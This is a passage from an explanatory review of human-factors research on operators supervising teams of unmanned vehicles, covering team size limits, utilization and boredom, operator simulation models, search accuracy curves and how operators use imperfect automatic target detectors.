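*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) reports a later, larger study in which 64 people did the same task with different versions of the software. In the basic version, the number of objects again peaked at about six vehicles, while losses grew as vehicles were added.

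Participants did not have to use all eight vehicles, so someone who could manage only six could have left two outside the maze and done as well as with six. Some did this, but the average participant sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. People with eight vehicles also sent too many in towards the end, noticed the mistake in the last minute and tried to get them out, often too late. Scores therefore fell beyond six vehicles partly because participants misjudged how many they could manage, an error that practice or a simple warning might reduce.

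### Predicting team sizes that nobody has tested

Testing every team size with real people is expensive, so Crandall and Cummings built a discrete-event simulation, a computer model that steps from event to event. It needs recordings of people working with one team size, which provide four things: how a robot's situation changes while the operator is helping it, how it changes while the robot is alone, which robot the operator tends to choose next, and how long that choice takes.

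The simulation then runs through an eight-minute mission. It picks a robot based on the operator's recorded habits, simulates the interaction while the other robots carry on alone, then picks the next robot, and repeats this until time runs out. To predict results for eight robots from sessions with four, the researchers added four robots to the simulation and assumed that the robots and the operator would behave as they had with four. Each prediction in the 2007 study is the average of 10,000 runs.

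The predictions had roughly the right shape but tended to be slightly pessimistic, with too few objects collected and too many robots lost. They were most accurate for the team size the data came from, which is a weak test, and got worse the more the predicted team size differed from it. Predictions based on two-robot sessions were the poorest. This is probably because the predictions were based on the assumption that people behave the same way with any team size, whereas the measurements had shown that someone with eight robots intervenes less and chooses differently.

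In the 2008 study, a model built from one version of the software also predicted reasonably well how changes to the display and to the vehicles' automation would affect results. In a harder test, the researchers used the model to search for a better order in which to help the vehicles, then had software impose that order on 12 new participants, each with eight vehicles. The model predicted that participants would collect significantly more objects than they did, and lose more than twice as many vehicles.

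Part of the error arose because participants took about 1.6 seconds longer over each interaction than the people whose data had gone into the model, apparently because they had not chosen the vehicle and first had to understand its situation. People had the same kind of delay with self-steering robots. When the researchers put in the longer times, both predictions fell within the margin of error. But they could make this correction only after running the experiment, so designers cannot rely on it to predict how untested software will perform. The model is safer for estimating how a team of five vehicles will perform from sessions with four or six.

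### Mixed teams

All these teams consisted of identical vehicles. Crandall and Cummings expect the same principles to apply to mixed teams but say that further issues would arise. The best evidence on mixed teams is Nehme's experiment, in which changing the mix of five vehicles changed the operators' utilization by about ten percentage points.

For such a team, a planner can add up the operator time each vehicle needs instead of counting the vehicles. The aircraft in the earlier example, with a 25-second search in every 85 seconds, takes 29 percent of the operator's time. One that needs only a two-second click in the same period takes about 2 percent. The second aircraft adds little work directly, but if its job is to find new places to search, as it was in Nehme's simulator, it also creates work for the rest of the team.

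### Several operators sharing several aircraft

When one person has too many vehicles, a partner can take some of them. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), a study by NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Israeli partners, had six pairs share either three or five simulated aircraft. One partner watched a building entrance in a city and the other watched a suburban road. They had to fire on armed vehicles, track military ones, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. They could hand aircraft to each other on request.

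Participants earned 55 percent of the possible points with three aircraft and 62 percent with five, averaged over three versions of the control software. In the city, they correctly marked 47 percent of civilian vehicles with three aircraft and 60 percent with five. On the road, the figures were 62 and 70 percent. Participants rated their workload at about the middle of the scale with both three and five aircraft.

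The total rose, but the result per aircraft fell from about 18 percentage points to 12. The extra aircraft may have helped partly because participants had to confirm a target with a second aircraft's camera before firing. With three aircraft between two people, one person's attack could leave the other with a single camera. All 12 participants were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had operated unmanned aircraft. No participant worked alone, so the experiment cannot show whether two people sharing five aircraft do better than two people each working with their own.

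The experiments with 24 robots address that question, though not conclusively. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, found that pairs who steered by hand searched a somewhat larger area when each person had 12 robots than when both shared all 24, but found no more victims. Among the pairs who shared, Wang, Lewis and Chien observed that nine of the 15 who steered by hand divided the robots between them anyway, while eight of the 15 with self-steering robots controlled all 24 robots jointly.

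Pairs who worked jointly found more victims than pairs who divided the robots. But most of the joint pairs also had self-steering robots, which independently increased the number of victims found. After an analysis separated the two effects, joint control still led to more victims found per area, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

### Why the published limits differ

| Study and task | People | Vehicles | Done by software | Results | Load on the operator |
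|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: steering and looking for victims | 15 | 4, 8 or 12 robots | Driving to waypoints | Best with 8, worse with 12 | Rose with team size |
| Wang and colleagues: looking only | 15 | 4, 8 or 12 robots | All driving | Twice the victims of the full job with 12 | Lower than in the full job |
| Crandall and Cummings, 2007: objects in a maze | 12 | 2, 4, 6 or 8 robots | Finding a path | Level after 6; more robots lost with 6 and 8 | More often helped the wrong robot |
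| Crandall and Cummings, 2008: same task | 64, across software versions | 2, 4, 6 or 8 vehicles | Finding a path (basic version) | Peak at about 6; losses rose | Last-minute rush with 8 |
| Wang and colleagues: victims, in pairs | 60 | 24 robots per pair | Driving to waypoints, or all route planning | 12.3 victims by hand, 15.9 with route planning | Slower marking with route planning |
| Fern and colleagues: watching vehicles, in pairs | 12 | 3 or 5 aircraft per pair | Flying to waypoints; more in some sessions | 55% of points with 3, 62% with 5 | No difference |

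Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues put the limit for direct control at 8 to 12 robots, and Wang, Hsu and colleagues cite studies in which people managed 3 to 12. Fern and colleagues, however, cite research in which operators with three or more aircraft struggled to follow all the sources and did not use every aircraft fully.

Much of the spread comes from how much the operator does by hand. The number also depends on what counts as a limit. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, an operator who collects 12 objects and loses two robots scores ten. If each lost robot took off five points instead of one, the same session would score two, and a smaller team that lost nothing would be better. An experiment scored only on finds, as the victim searches were, will tend to favour larger teams.

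Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues tested only teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 4 and 12. Their peak of 8 robots may therefore not differ from Crandall and Cummings's peak of 6.

Few of these results have been repeated independently. The peak at eight comes from the 15 people who did the full job. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) describes the same pattern in almost the same words, but probably uses the same data. The levelling-off at six appeared in two experiments, both from one laboratory. A literature review, *How many Robots is too many?*, found 658 records from 2000 onwards on one person controlling several robots, but only 35 met its criteria. Perkins and colleagues published escape-room experiments in 2025, but these tested how many robots people keep active, so they don't show whether six or eight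 would still be the best number for finding targets.

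## How do overload and boredom affect the operator?

Because vehicles need different amounts of attention, researchers often compare workloads by utilization, the share of time an operator is busy, instead of by number of vehicles. Operators with very high utilization have little or no time for anything unexpected, and those with very low utilization may stop paying attention. The evidence that overload does harm is stronger than the evidence that boredom does.

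### Working out utilization from a log

Utilization is calculated from the simulator's log, which records when each action starts and ends. The log below covers two and a half minutes of an invented mission with five vehicles. The times are close to those in Nehme's experiment, in which a search took about 25 seconds and changing a route took about three.

| Time | Action | Seconds busy |
|---|---|---|
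| 0:00–0:24 | Search the image from vehicle 2 | 24 |
| 0:31–0:34 | Route vehicle 4 around a threat area | 3 |
| 0:40–1:07 | Search the image from vehicle 1 | 27 |
| 1:15–1:18 | Send vehicle 3 to a nearer location | 3 |
| 1:20–1:42 | Search the image from vehicle 5 | 22 |
| 1:55–2:21 | Search the image from vehicle 3 | 26 |

The operator was busy for 105 of the 150 seconds, so utilization was 70 percent. The other 45 seconds count as idle, but if the operator spent 20 of them deciding what to do next, true utilization would be 83 percent.

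Nehme could not fully measure this thinking time, because participants often dealt with another vehicle between considering a new route and entering it. Only cases without such an interruption were usable. In a computer model that included thinking time estimated from these cases, utilization approached 100 percent at about nine vehicles, though this limit applies only to that simulator. Two experiments that both report 70 percent utilization may therefore describe quite different workloads, depending on what the researchers counted.

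Another way to measure workload is to give people a second task and see how much of it they get done. Whetten and colleagues had people, working alone or in pairs, search for bombs and mines with 14 simulated robots while a "commander" asked them a question in a chat window every 12 or 13 seconds. People in pairs each answered 42 percent more questions than people working alone and felt 27 percent less time pressure. They also each operated more than a third fewer robots, so the second task did reflect their lighter load.

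### Where the 70 percent threshold comes from

Researchers often cite 70 percent utilization as the level above which performance suffers. The figure comes in large part from an experiment that Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise highly autonomous missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets, while also doing other tasks of varying difficulty.

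Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three performance measures and had worse situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain noted that air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11. They concluded that 70 percent was a valid threshold for predicting a marked drop in performance, and suggested that it might help planners decide how many operators other systems need.

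The experiment tested no number between 12 and 16, so the decline could have begun anywhere in that range. The main task was replanning, so the threshold may not apply to searching images.

Nehme tested this in a search mission with 74 participants. For each 2.5-minute quarter of a session, Nehme calculated utilization and measured how long participants took to react when a new threat area crossed a vehicle's route. Avoiding threats was their top priority, so a slow reaction probably meant that they had not noticed the threat at first. The table lists the differences that stood out between utilization bands.

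| Team of five | When reactions were slower |
|---|---|
| Five aircraft | At 70–90% utilization than at 60–70% |
| Three aircraft, two undersea vehicles | At 80–90%, and also at 30–40%, than at 40–70% |
| Two aircraft, two undersea vehicles, one high-altitude aircraft | At 80–90% than at 40–70%; at 60–70% than at 30–40% |

The harm from high utilization thus appeared above 70 percent with one team and above 80 percent with the other two. For the five aircraft, the overall difference between bands fell just short of the usual level of statistical significance. Scores fit the threshold better, since across all three teams participants found fewer targets at 70–80 percent than at 60–70 percent, and fewer still at 80–90 percent.

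A participant who is 80 percent busy is usually in the middle of a search and may finish it before dealing with the threat, even if they noticed it at once. This may explain part of the delay more simply than lost awareness does.

Cummings worked on both experiments, and both used simulators. Their results make 70 percent a reasonable figure for planning, but performance seems to decline gradually around that level.

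### A simulated operator who reacts late

Nehme built the link between utilization and slow reactions into a discrete-event simulation, which Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) also describe in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. It treats the operator as a single server with a queue and works through a mission in five steps:

1. An event arrives. A vehicle may need a search, have nothing to do, have a nearer location it could go to, or have a threat area across its route. Threat areas appear whatever the operator is doing. New images depend on the operator, because a vehicle cannot fetch the next one until the operator has dealt with the last.
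2. The event joins the queue. A rule fixed in advance sets the order, such as first come, first served, or searches before changes of route. The operator always finishes one task before starting another.
3. The operator serves the event. The computer draws the time this takes at random from a distribution fitted to the times of real participants, and adds time for switching and deciding.
4. The vehicle carries on alone. The computer draws another random time, which is how long the vehicle will run before it next needs the operator.
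5. The computer adds a delay to that time. It calculates the operator's utilization up to that point and reads off a curve how long someone that busy would take to notice the vehicle.

Suppose a vehicle will reach its next location in 60 seconds, and the curve gives a delay of 5 seconds at 65 percent utilization and 20 seconds at 85 percent. The less busy operator can start the search after 65 seconds, but the busier one can start only after 80 seconds, even if no other vehicle is waiting.

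The delay also keeps utilization from rising without limit. A busy operator notices vehicles later, so each vehicle brings in fewer images, and the operator becomes a little less busy. Without the delay, the simulated operator completes more work than real people do.

Nehme drew the curve as a U, with long delays for operators who have too little or too much to do. The shape comes from a psychological rule that performance is best at a medium level of arousal. Yerkes and Dodson's original experiments behind the rule, published in 1908, tested how the strength of a stimulus affects learning. Hebb proposed the version about arousal in 1955. Nehme treated utilization as a measure of arousal and assumed that awareness rises and falls with performance.

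The reaction times support the right-hand side of the U, where high utilization is linked to long delays. On the left-hand side the results conflict. At 30–40 percent utilization, participants with one team reacted more slowly, while those with another reacted faster. Donmez and colleagues emphasize only the link at high utilization. They also attribute the delays to "attention inefficiencies" instead of lost situation awareness, which is more cautious because a log shows that someone reacted late but not why.

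### How much the delay improves predictions

Nehme first tried the delay on older data from Crandall and Cummings's maze task, comparing three versions of the simulation over 10,000 runs. Without any delay, the simulated operators collected too many objects with four, six and eight robots. A delay that followed a simple U-shaped curve reduced the error slightly. A modified curve, with no delay between 30 and 70 percent utilization and longer delays outside that range, reduced it most.

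This is weak evidence for the delay, because Nehme chose the height of the modified curve to minimize the error on the same data. The curve was therefore almost certain to fit better than one with no delay. With two robots, the delay did not improve the fit, because the simulated operators were already collecting too few objects. Real people with two robots gave themselves extra work that the simulation did not include.

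The later experiment with five vehicles is a better test because Nehme could measure the delay from participants' reactions to threats. With this delay included, the simulation reproduced average scores, search waits and utilization for all three teams within the margin of error. Donmez and colleagues report that the measured delay made the simulation more accurate at both reproducing the data and predicting results for other teams.

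Nehme based the predictions on the team with three aircraft and two undersea vehicles, changing only the vehicles. The predictions for five aircraft were within the margin of error. Those for the most mixed team were less accurate, underestimating utilization and overestimating scores. Participants with that team took about three seconds longer on each search than Nehme had assumed in the simulation.

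The predicted waits for the mixed team were accurate, but only because two errors cancelled out. The simulated search times were too short, which reduced the predicted waits. The simulation also assumed that participants would often change routes before doing a search, as they had with the first team, and this increased the waits. A designer who checked only the waits would have overestimated the simulation's accuracy.

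Search times need the most careful measurement. When Nehme put errors of 5 to 20 percent into the simulation, errors in search times affected its predictions more than equal errors in how often vehicles arrived, and the predicted waits were affected most.

### Hours with almost nothing to do

Better automation reduces utilization and can leave the operator with very little to do on a long mission. Wohleber et al. (2019) write in *Vigilance and Automation* that military drone missions are often monotonous, which makes operators tired, bored and easily distracted. Psychologists call the resulting loss of attention over time a vigilance decrement.

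Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines over time. Peter Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control. A real control station need not do either. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that automation itself makes the decline more likely, because it leaves people watching instead of acting. Designers can largely solve the problem with a better display if Hancock is right, but if Warm is right, it will get worse as the vehicles improve, however good the display.

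Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied boredom in four-hour sessions. Participants supervised four simulated vehicles, helped by software that planned the vehicles' schedules, sometimes imperfectly. The system required their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

Participants were distracted for almost half the time on average, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task over the four hours. Yet they generally reacted to events more quickly as the session went on, perhaps because of practice, so faster reactions did not mean they were paying more attention.

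Distraction did not always lead to poor results. The best participant was attentive for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. The second-best participant checked the display at regular intervals and helped the software when necessary. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session.

Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. But the habits of a few top performers are weak evidence for this, because some of them may have been lucky about when they looked away. The evidence would be stronger if people taught to check at intervals did better than people given no such advice.

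Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, appears to describe the same experiment and adds that participants gave themselves extra work. Utilization in every group drifted towards a similar level, well above what the mission required. Busier participants did better at searching for targets and destroying hostile ones, but their extra commands made it harder for the software to track targets. Participants who kept their attention on the task did better, especially at tracking.

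It is harder to tell whether boredom lowered performance overall, because all three groups had little to do. Hart compared them with people who had a moderate workload in an earlier study and found that the three groups did better in some respects and worse in others. Other differences between the two studies may have influenced this result.

Time on the job also affects performance, apart from boredom. In another simulated four-hour drone mission, performance began to fall after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45 minutes, under both high and low workload. Nehme's sessions lasted ten minutes and Crandall and Cummings's maze sessions lasted eight, so both ended before such a decline would have started. Actual drone missions last 8 to 12 hours, according to Hart, so operators may well miss more on them than the short experiments suggest.

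One remedy for boredom is to use alerts to draw the operator's attention back to the task. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had each participant complete two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted for much of the session, but may not suit those who could stay attentive on their own. Alerting every operator at fixed times would therefore interrupt some of the best ones for little benefit.

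### Why a low average can hide missed targets

Average utilization does not show when the work arrived. If an operator has 21 images to search in a 20-minute mission and each takes 25 seconds, the work totals 525 seconds. Utilization is then 44 percent, well below the threshold.

Now suppose that nine of the images arrive well spread out, but the other twelve arrive 20 seconds apart. The operator needs 25 seconds for each, so each vehicle in this group waits 5 seconds longer than the one before it, and the twelfth waits 55 seconds. If the images show moving targets that stay in view for only 30 seconds after the vehicle arrives, the last five are gone before the operator looks. The operator is fully busy for five minutes and 25 percent busy for the other 15.

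A quiet period before the burst makes this worse. If the operator is distracted and notices the first alert 20 seconds late, every vehicle in the burst waits 20 seconds longer, and nine targets are lost instead of five. Average utilization is still 44 percent, because the operator does the same searches for the same length of time.

In MAUVE, vehicles waited mostly because operators had not noticed them. Similarly, Bertuccelli and Cummings's participants missed many targets although they were busy only 43 to 46 percent of the time.

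Waits were also longer in Nehme's simulation when the vehicles' tasks varied more in length, even when the total workload stayed the same. Searching the next few images quickly does not bring back a target that left during a long search.

Simulations can also miss such cases. Nehme's simulated operators all chose tasks by the same rule, and all took the average time to notice a vehicle at a given utilization, so their waits and scores varied less than those of real participants. A designer who needs to know how badly a mission can go should therefore look at minute-by-minute utilization and the longest waits, and allow for even longer waits in practice.

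### Watching the operator as well as the log

Overload shows up in a log only after it has begun to affect the operator's actions, so researchers have looked for earlier signs in the operator's eyes and body. Breslow and colleagues, who adapted the fan-out formula to model changing workload, used eye movements to track which vehicles the operator was looking at. Their model used this, along with how soon each vehicle would need help, to predict when the operator was about to let an aircraft enter a hazard area.

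The system then warned the operator at those moments. Operators who got these warnings had half as much damage to their aircraft as operators who got none. This is a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of it came from good timing and how much from having any warning. A fairer comparison would be with operators who got warnings at random or fixed times.

The model Breslow and colleagues developed on one task also worked well on variants of that task. Models also need to work on new people, which is especially important when they use measures such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity. In the four-hour mission in which performance fell after 15 minutes, brain recordings changed in ways that earlier studies had linked to perceived workload. But a computer may not be able to recognise overload in one person from a pattern found across a group.

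People differ a great deal in these measures even at rest. If researchers train a system on part of each person's recordings and test it on the remainder, the system can learn what is normal for each person, and its accuracy will look better than it would with a new operator. For example, it might classify a new operator with a naturally fast heart rate as overloaded before any vehicle arrives. To estimate accuracy for new operators, researchers can test the system on one person's recordings after training it only on everyone else's.

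## How reliably are targets found in the images?

When participants supervising six simulated aircraft had to give an answer on every image, they marked the wrong place about a quarter of the time. In data from the multi-vehicle simulator, errors were most common in the longest searches. Psychologists' standard model of such decisions predicts that a longer look at an image improves accuracy. The data are compatible with that prediction because the images that take longest to search are usually also the hardest.

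### How evidence builds up

The drift-diffusion model describes how people choose between two answers, such as "target" and "no target". It treats the evidence a person has collected so far as a single number, which starts at zero. Signs of a target raise the number, and signs that there is none lower it. The person answers when the number reaches an upper or lower threshold.

Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, write the change in the evidence x over a short time dt as:

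dx = A dt + c dW

A is the drift, the average rate at which evidence builds up towards the correct answer. The term dW is random noise, and c is its strength. Errors occur when noise carries the total to the wrong threshold. A clear image has a high drift, so people answer quickly and are usually right. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (2022) explains that evidence builds up more slowly and less reliably when the image is ambiguous.

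People who want to be more certain can wait for more evidence, which in the model means moving the thresholds further from zero. Noise is then less likely to reach the wrong threshold first, but the decision takes longer. Bertuccelli and colleagues give formulas for both effects. For someone who starts without leaning towards either answer and has thresholds at a distance z from zero, they simplify to:

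chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2Az/c²))

average time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

Suppose the noise strength is 1, and the drift is 0.2 per second for a clear image and 0.1 for a cluttered one. The formulas then give these results:

| | Threshold at 5 | Threshold at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 19 s, 88% correct | 34 s, 95% correct |
| Cluttered image | 23 s, 73% correct | 48 s, 82% correct |

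On either image, the person who waits for more evidence takes longer and is right more often.

In the simulator's search tasks, every image contained a target, and the operator had to mark its location rather than choose between two answers. A guess at a location in a large image is nearly always wrong, whereas a guess between two answers is right half the time. Bertuccelli and colleagues therefore thought the two-answer model might be too simple for cluttered images, and they estimated accuracy directly from experimental data.

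### Longer searches, more errors

The data came from Nehme's experiments with RESCHU. The researchers fitted a curve to the time participants spent on each search and whether they found the target:

detection probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2.3 + 0.037t))

Here t is the search time in seconds. For a 25-second search, the sum in the inner brackets is −2.3 + 0.925, or −1.375. The exponential of this is 0.25, and 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.80.

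| Search time | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 15 s | 0.85 |
| 25 s | 0.80 |
| 64 s | 0.48 |
| 118 s | 0.11 |

The odds of a correct answer halve about every 19 seconds. After 62 seconds, a wrong answer is more likely than a right one.

The original papers print the slope as −0.037, which would make accuracy rise with search time, to almost 100 percent at 118 seconds. The negative slope appears in Bertuccelli and colleagues, in Bertuccelli and Cummings, and in Bertuccelli, Pellegrino and Cummings (2010), *Choice Modeling of Relook Tasks for UAV Search Missions*. But the papers' figures show a falling curve, and a table in the paper by Bertuccelli and colleagues fits only +0.037. It lists a target worth 7.4 points that takes 118 seconds to search, and gives the expected reward as 0.8 points. A slope of +0.037 gives an accuracy of 0.11 at 118 seconds, and so a reward of 7.4 × 0.11, or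 about 0.8 points, whereas the printed slope would give 7.4 points.

The curve is also much less certain for long searches than for short ones. The researchers give a range of 0.025 to 0.05 for the size of the slope. If only the slope changes within this range, the detection probability varies from 74 to 84 percent at 25 seconds and from 3 to 34 percent at 118 seconds.

Few searches last that long. Search times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most searches are fairly short and a few are very long. The density is:

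f(t) = 1 ÷ (tσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln t − μ)² ÷ (2σ²))

The fitted values are μ = 3.1 and σ² = 0.6. The median search time is exp(3.1), or about 22 seconds, but long searches raise the average to 30 seconds. About one search in ten lasts more than a minute, and fewer than two in a hundred last 118 seconds or more.

Even these figures may overstate the long searches. The papers give 0.6 as the variance, but if it is the standard deviation, the average is about 27 seconds, which fits better with the averages of 24 to 28 seconds that Nehme reported.

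### Does looking longer cause errors?

Bertuccelli and Cummings say that search accuracy can decline with time, and they connect this decline with research on vigilance. Taken literally, this means an operator who has studied an image for 40 seconds should stop, because looking longer will make the answer worse.

The data cannot show how searching longer affects accuracy, because participants chose when to stop, either when they thought they had found the target or when they gave up. Someone looking for a fighter jet in the open finds it within seconds and is nearly always right, but may spend a minute looking for a helicopter pad in a crowded city and still get it wrong. Short searches are therefore mostly of easy images and long ones mostly of hard images, so the curve compares accuracy on different images.

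The worked example has the same pattern. A person who keeps the threshold at 5 spends four seconds longer on the cluttered image than on the clear one and is right less often. If a researcher pooled the results from the two images, longer searches would seem to cause errors, even though waiting for more evidence improves accuracy on each image.

Karşılar and colleagues found a mild version of this in the laboratory. Ten people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, sometimes with a deadline of 0.8 or 1 second. Slower answers were slightly less accurate. A model with fixed thresholds produced the same decline when the quality of the evidence varied between trials. The decline could therefore occur without people settling for less evidence as the deadline approached. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* describes the mechanism, in which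 high drift (rapid accumulation of evidence) leads to fast correct answers and low drift leads to slow errors.

This happened even though the same share of dots moved together in every trial. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, ask whether identifiable causes could explain such variation. In the simulator, one obvious cause is that the researchers deliberately mixed easy and hard images, so the effect should be much stronger there than with the dots.

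Difficulty may not explain the whole curve. Bertuccelli and Cummings suggest that participants made mistakes because they had to answer before they could move on to the waiting vehicles. Some probably guessed. The dot experiment does not rule this out. Its decisions took about a second, which Karşılar and colleagues suggest may be too short for people to change how much evidence they require, while a 40-second search leaves plenty of time. But an operator who gives up and guesses errs by stopping too soon, so this is no reason to think that looking longer does harm.

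An experiment could test whether looking longer makes people worse at finding targets by showing the same images to different people for randomly chosen times. If people who had to look at an image for 60 seconds did worse than people who had 20 seconds with it, the longer looking would be the cause.

Until then, it is safer to use the curve to predict accuracy than to decide when operators should stop searching. An answer that took 60 seconds is worth a second opinion, and a planner can use expected search time as a sign of difficulty when deciding which images come first. But cutting every search off at 25 seconds would not make operators 80 percent accurate on the hard images. For the same reason, a high error rate on images that operators put off and reopen does not show that the second look caused the errors.

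The curve probably overestimates how often operators would find targets in real missions, where most images are empty. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, cite several studies in which people stopped searching earlier when targets were rare.

### What automatic detection changes

Software that removes most of the empty images would save the operator a lot of time. Suppose a mission returns 1,000 images, of which 10 contain a target, and a detector flags 95 percent of the images with a target and 5 percent of those without. On average, it flags 9.5 images with targets and 49.5 without, or 59 in all. At 20 seconds each, the operator can check these in about 20 minutes, whereas checking all 1,000 would take 5.6 hours.

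The detector classifies about 95 percent of the images correctly, but only about one in six of its flags is correct. So many images are empty that even a small error rate produces more false flags than there are targets. If the 1,000 images contained only one target, about one flag in 54 would be correct.

If the operator recognises the target in 80 percent of the flagged images that contain one, they will find an average of 7.6 of the ten targets. Without the detector, an equally accurate operator would find eight, but the search would take 5.6 hours. In 20 minutes, that operator could search 60 images and would find an average of half a target. The detector therefore helps a great deal when time is short, but does not help when the operator has time to search every image without losing accuracy.

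The operator saves time only by leaving the other 941 images unopened, and so won't find any targets the detector missed in them. A spot check of 50 unflagged images, chosen at random, would take another 17 minutes and have only about a 3 percent chance of including one with a missed target.

### How good are current detectors?

Current detectors find fewer than 95 percent of targets even in good conditions, and in bad conditions they can fail completely. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on aerial photographs used in search-and-rescue research. In clear daylight, the detectors found 75 to 79 percent of the people in high-altitude images and 88 to 89 percent in lower-altitude images.

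The researchers then altered the photographs to imitate bad conditions. When they reduced the light to about a twentieth of its original level, roughly that of a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either set. They also tried one detector on 300 real night photographs, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. Those photographs showed city scenes unlike the ones in its training data, so darkness may not explain the whole failure.

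Training the detectors on darkened images helped only a little. In the artificially dark photographs, hit rates rose from zero to between 6 and 19 percent. In the real night photographs, the retrained detector found four people instead of two.

A detector that does not work in the dark flags nothing, so the operator sees the same result as for an area with nobody in it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that human oversight fails here because the operator sees no mistake to correct. They suggest having the aircraft measure light levels and telling operators when the detector is unreliable.

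When there was glare on the water, the detectors still found more than 60 percent of the people, but one detector's false alarms rose from 33 to 655 over 862 images. An operator would notice these false alarms but would have to spend time on them.

False-alarm rates also differ greatly between detectors. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested three detectors that search for whatever the user describes in words. On 4,400 images without people, one reported a person in 43 percent, another in 27 percent and the third in none. A 43 percent rate would produce about 426 false flags in the example mission, which would take almost two and a half hours to check. The detector with no false alarms isn't necessarily the best, because a detector that never reported anything would also have none.

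Results from standard test images may also be a poor guide to performance in real searches. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that detectors using colour images rarely find people who are lying still or partly hidden, as many missing people would be.

In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), software also plans the routes. The operator describes the mission in one sentence, and a vision-language model, which processes images and text, examines the pictures from each drone. In simulation, the system located the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 missions and sent back a median of 37 frames per mission. In a typical oil spill mission, 95 percent of these frames showed the spill, but in a typical wildfire mission only 57 percent showed the fire.

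Five of the 11 failures occurred because the planned routes did not pass over the incident, and an operator looking only at the returned frames could not have noticed this. No human operators took part, so the study does not show how well people would check the routes or the frames.

### How operators use an imperfect detector

The calculation for the example mission assumed that operators search equally well with and without a detector. Experiments suggest that they do not, and that the benefit can be smaller than expected.

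Smith and colleagues tested 36 active-duty military personnel on sonar images of the sea floor, which unmanned vehicles collect for operators to search for threats. Software circled likely targets, with some misses and false alarms, but participants still had to check every image. They found 79.4 percent of the main targets with the circles and 78.7 percent without. They rejected about 22 percent of the correct circles and accepted about 27 percent of the false ones. The circles did not clearly save time either, since participants took 103 minutes with them and 89 without.

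Participants in the study also stayed awake for more than 24 hours, and their hit rate with the circles stayed at about 80 percent. Nobody did the task late at night without the circles, so the software may have protected them against fatigue, or their hit rate might have stayed the same without it.

A common rule of thumb is that an aid must be right at least 70 percent of the time to be better than no aid. Wohleber et al. take it from a 2007 review of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon. It is unrelated to the 70 percent threshold for utilization. In their experiment, 131 students supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours while software marked supposed enemy tanks in the images. The software's recommendations were correct 60 percent of the time for some students and 86.7 percent for the others. Students with the more reliable software were more accurate, but the experiment did not test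 the rule because every group had an aid.

As the two hours went on, the students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations about the tanks. They relied on it too much at first and too little by the end. Wohleber et al. had expected tired people to rely on it more. They suggest that the students came to see checking the software as one more task and saved effort by ignoring it.

An aid that is more than 70 percent reliable does not necessarily improve performance. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021) tested an aid that was 85 percent reliable, and participants were more accurate without it. A single reliability figure also gives little information about a detector for rare targets, as the false flags in the example mission show.

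False alarms and misses affect operators differently. After many false alarms, people respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. After many misses, they stop trusting the absence of an alert and check the raw data themselves. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found eye movements consistent with this distinction when an aid monitored the health of a simulated aircraft. Checking for misses is a particular problem for an operator with several vehicles, because it takes time away from the other vehicles.

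Operators also judge a detector by the errors they can see. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that participants gave lower ratings to software that missed easily visible people. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which errors on easy targets reduced trust even though the aid performed perfectly on difficult ones. An operator may reject a detector because of one obvious mistake, even though the detector would be most useful on hard images.

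High trust does not prove that a detector is good. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants reported less mental demand with an AI assistant (1.43) than without it (2.29), and they rated the assistant highly for trust. These ratings do not measure whether people make better decisions with the assistant.

A mark on one object can also make people overlook another. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. An operator who checks a marked truck might miss an unmarked missile launcher beside it. A better detector can also make the errors it still makes more harmful. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, found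 that people tended to stop searching too soon when a usually reliable cue marked the wrong place.

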